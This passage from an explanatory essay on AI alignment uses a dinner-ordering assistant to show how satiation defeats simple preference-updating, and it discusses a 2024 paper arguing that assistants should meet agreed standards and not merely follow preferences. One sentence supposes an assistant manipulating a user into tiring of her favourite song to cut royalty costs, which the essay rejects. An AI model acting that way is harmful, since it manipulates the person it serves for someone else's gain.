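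Their model is about values that drift or suddenly shift, and the same advice helps less with satiation. Suppose the dinner assistant estimates how much the woman wants curry in this way, starting from 10, and orders curry whenever the estimate is above soup's 6. With *λ* at 0.1, the estimate has fallen only to about 7.6 by Friday, so she gets five curries and 14 points. With *λ* at 1, the assistant always acts on what she wanted the evening before. It orders curry on Monday and Tuesday, soup on Wednesday and Thursday, and curry on Friday, for 33 points. This is still short of 42, because the assistant notices that she is tired of curry only after she has eaten it again. To do better, it has to predict the effect of the dinner it is about to order, which requires a model of satiation and not just faster updating.

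### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are the wrong target for AI systems. One reason they give is that commonly used reward functions score each step from the present situation alone, so they can't express preferences that extend over time, such as wanting curry but not two evenings running. They recommend richer ways to represent preferences, including temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens before or after what. In the curry example, it is enough to add a record of the previous evening's meal to the situation being scored.

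Their main reason is that preferences change, depend on context, and come from deeper reasons and values. This makes it unclear what it means to align a system with someone's preferences. They propose that a general-purpose assistant should instead meet standards for a good assistant that everyone with a stake has negotiated and agreed on.

The proposal changes little for ordinary satiation. A good assistant who knows that the woman had curry yesterday will send soup today, but he still has to learn her preferences to know that she likes soup. It matters more when a person's wants alone don't settle what to do. A good assistant wouldn't make someone tired of her favourite song to save money on royalties, even if she ended up happy with the replacement. He would also remind the violinist of her concert before helping her cancel it.

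It is less clear what a good assistant would do when Alice asks for fries. Some people would expect him to keep to her original instruction, while others would think it insulting to refuse an adult her dinner. Alice could settle much of this when she gives the instruction, by saying how long it should last and what she must do to cancel it.
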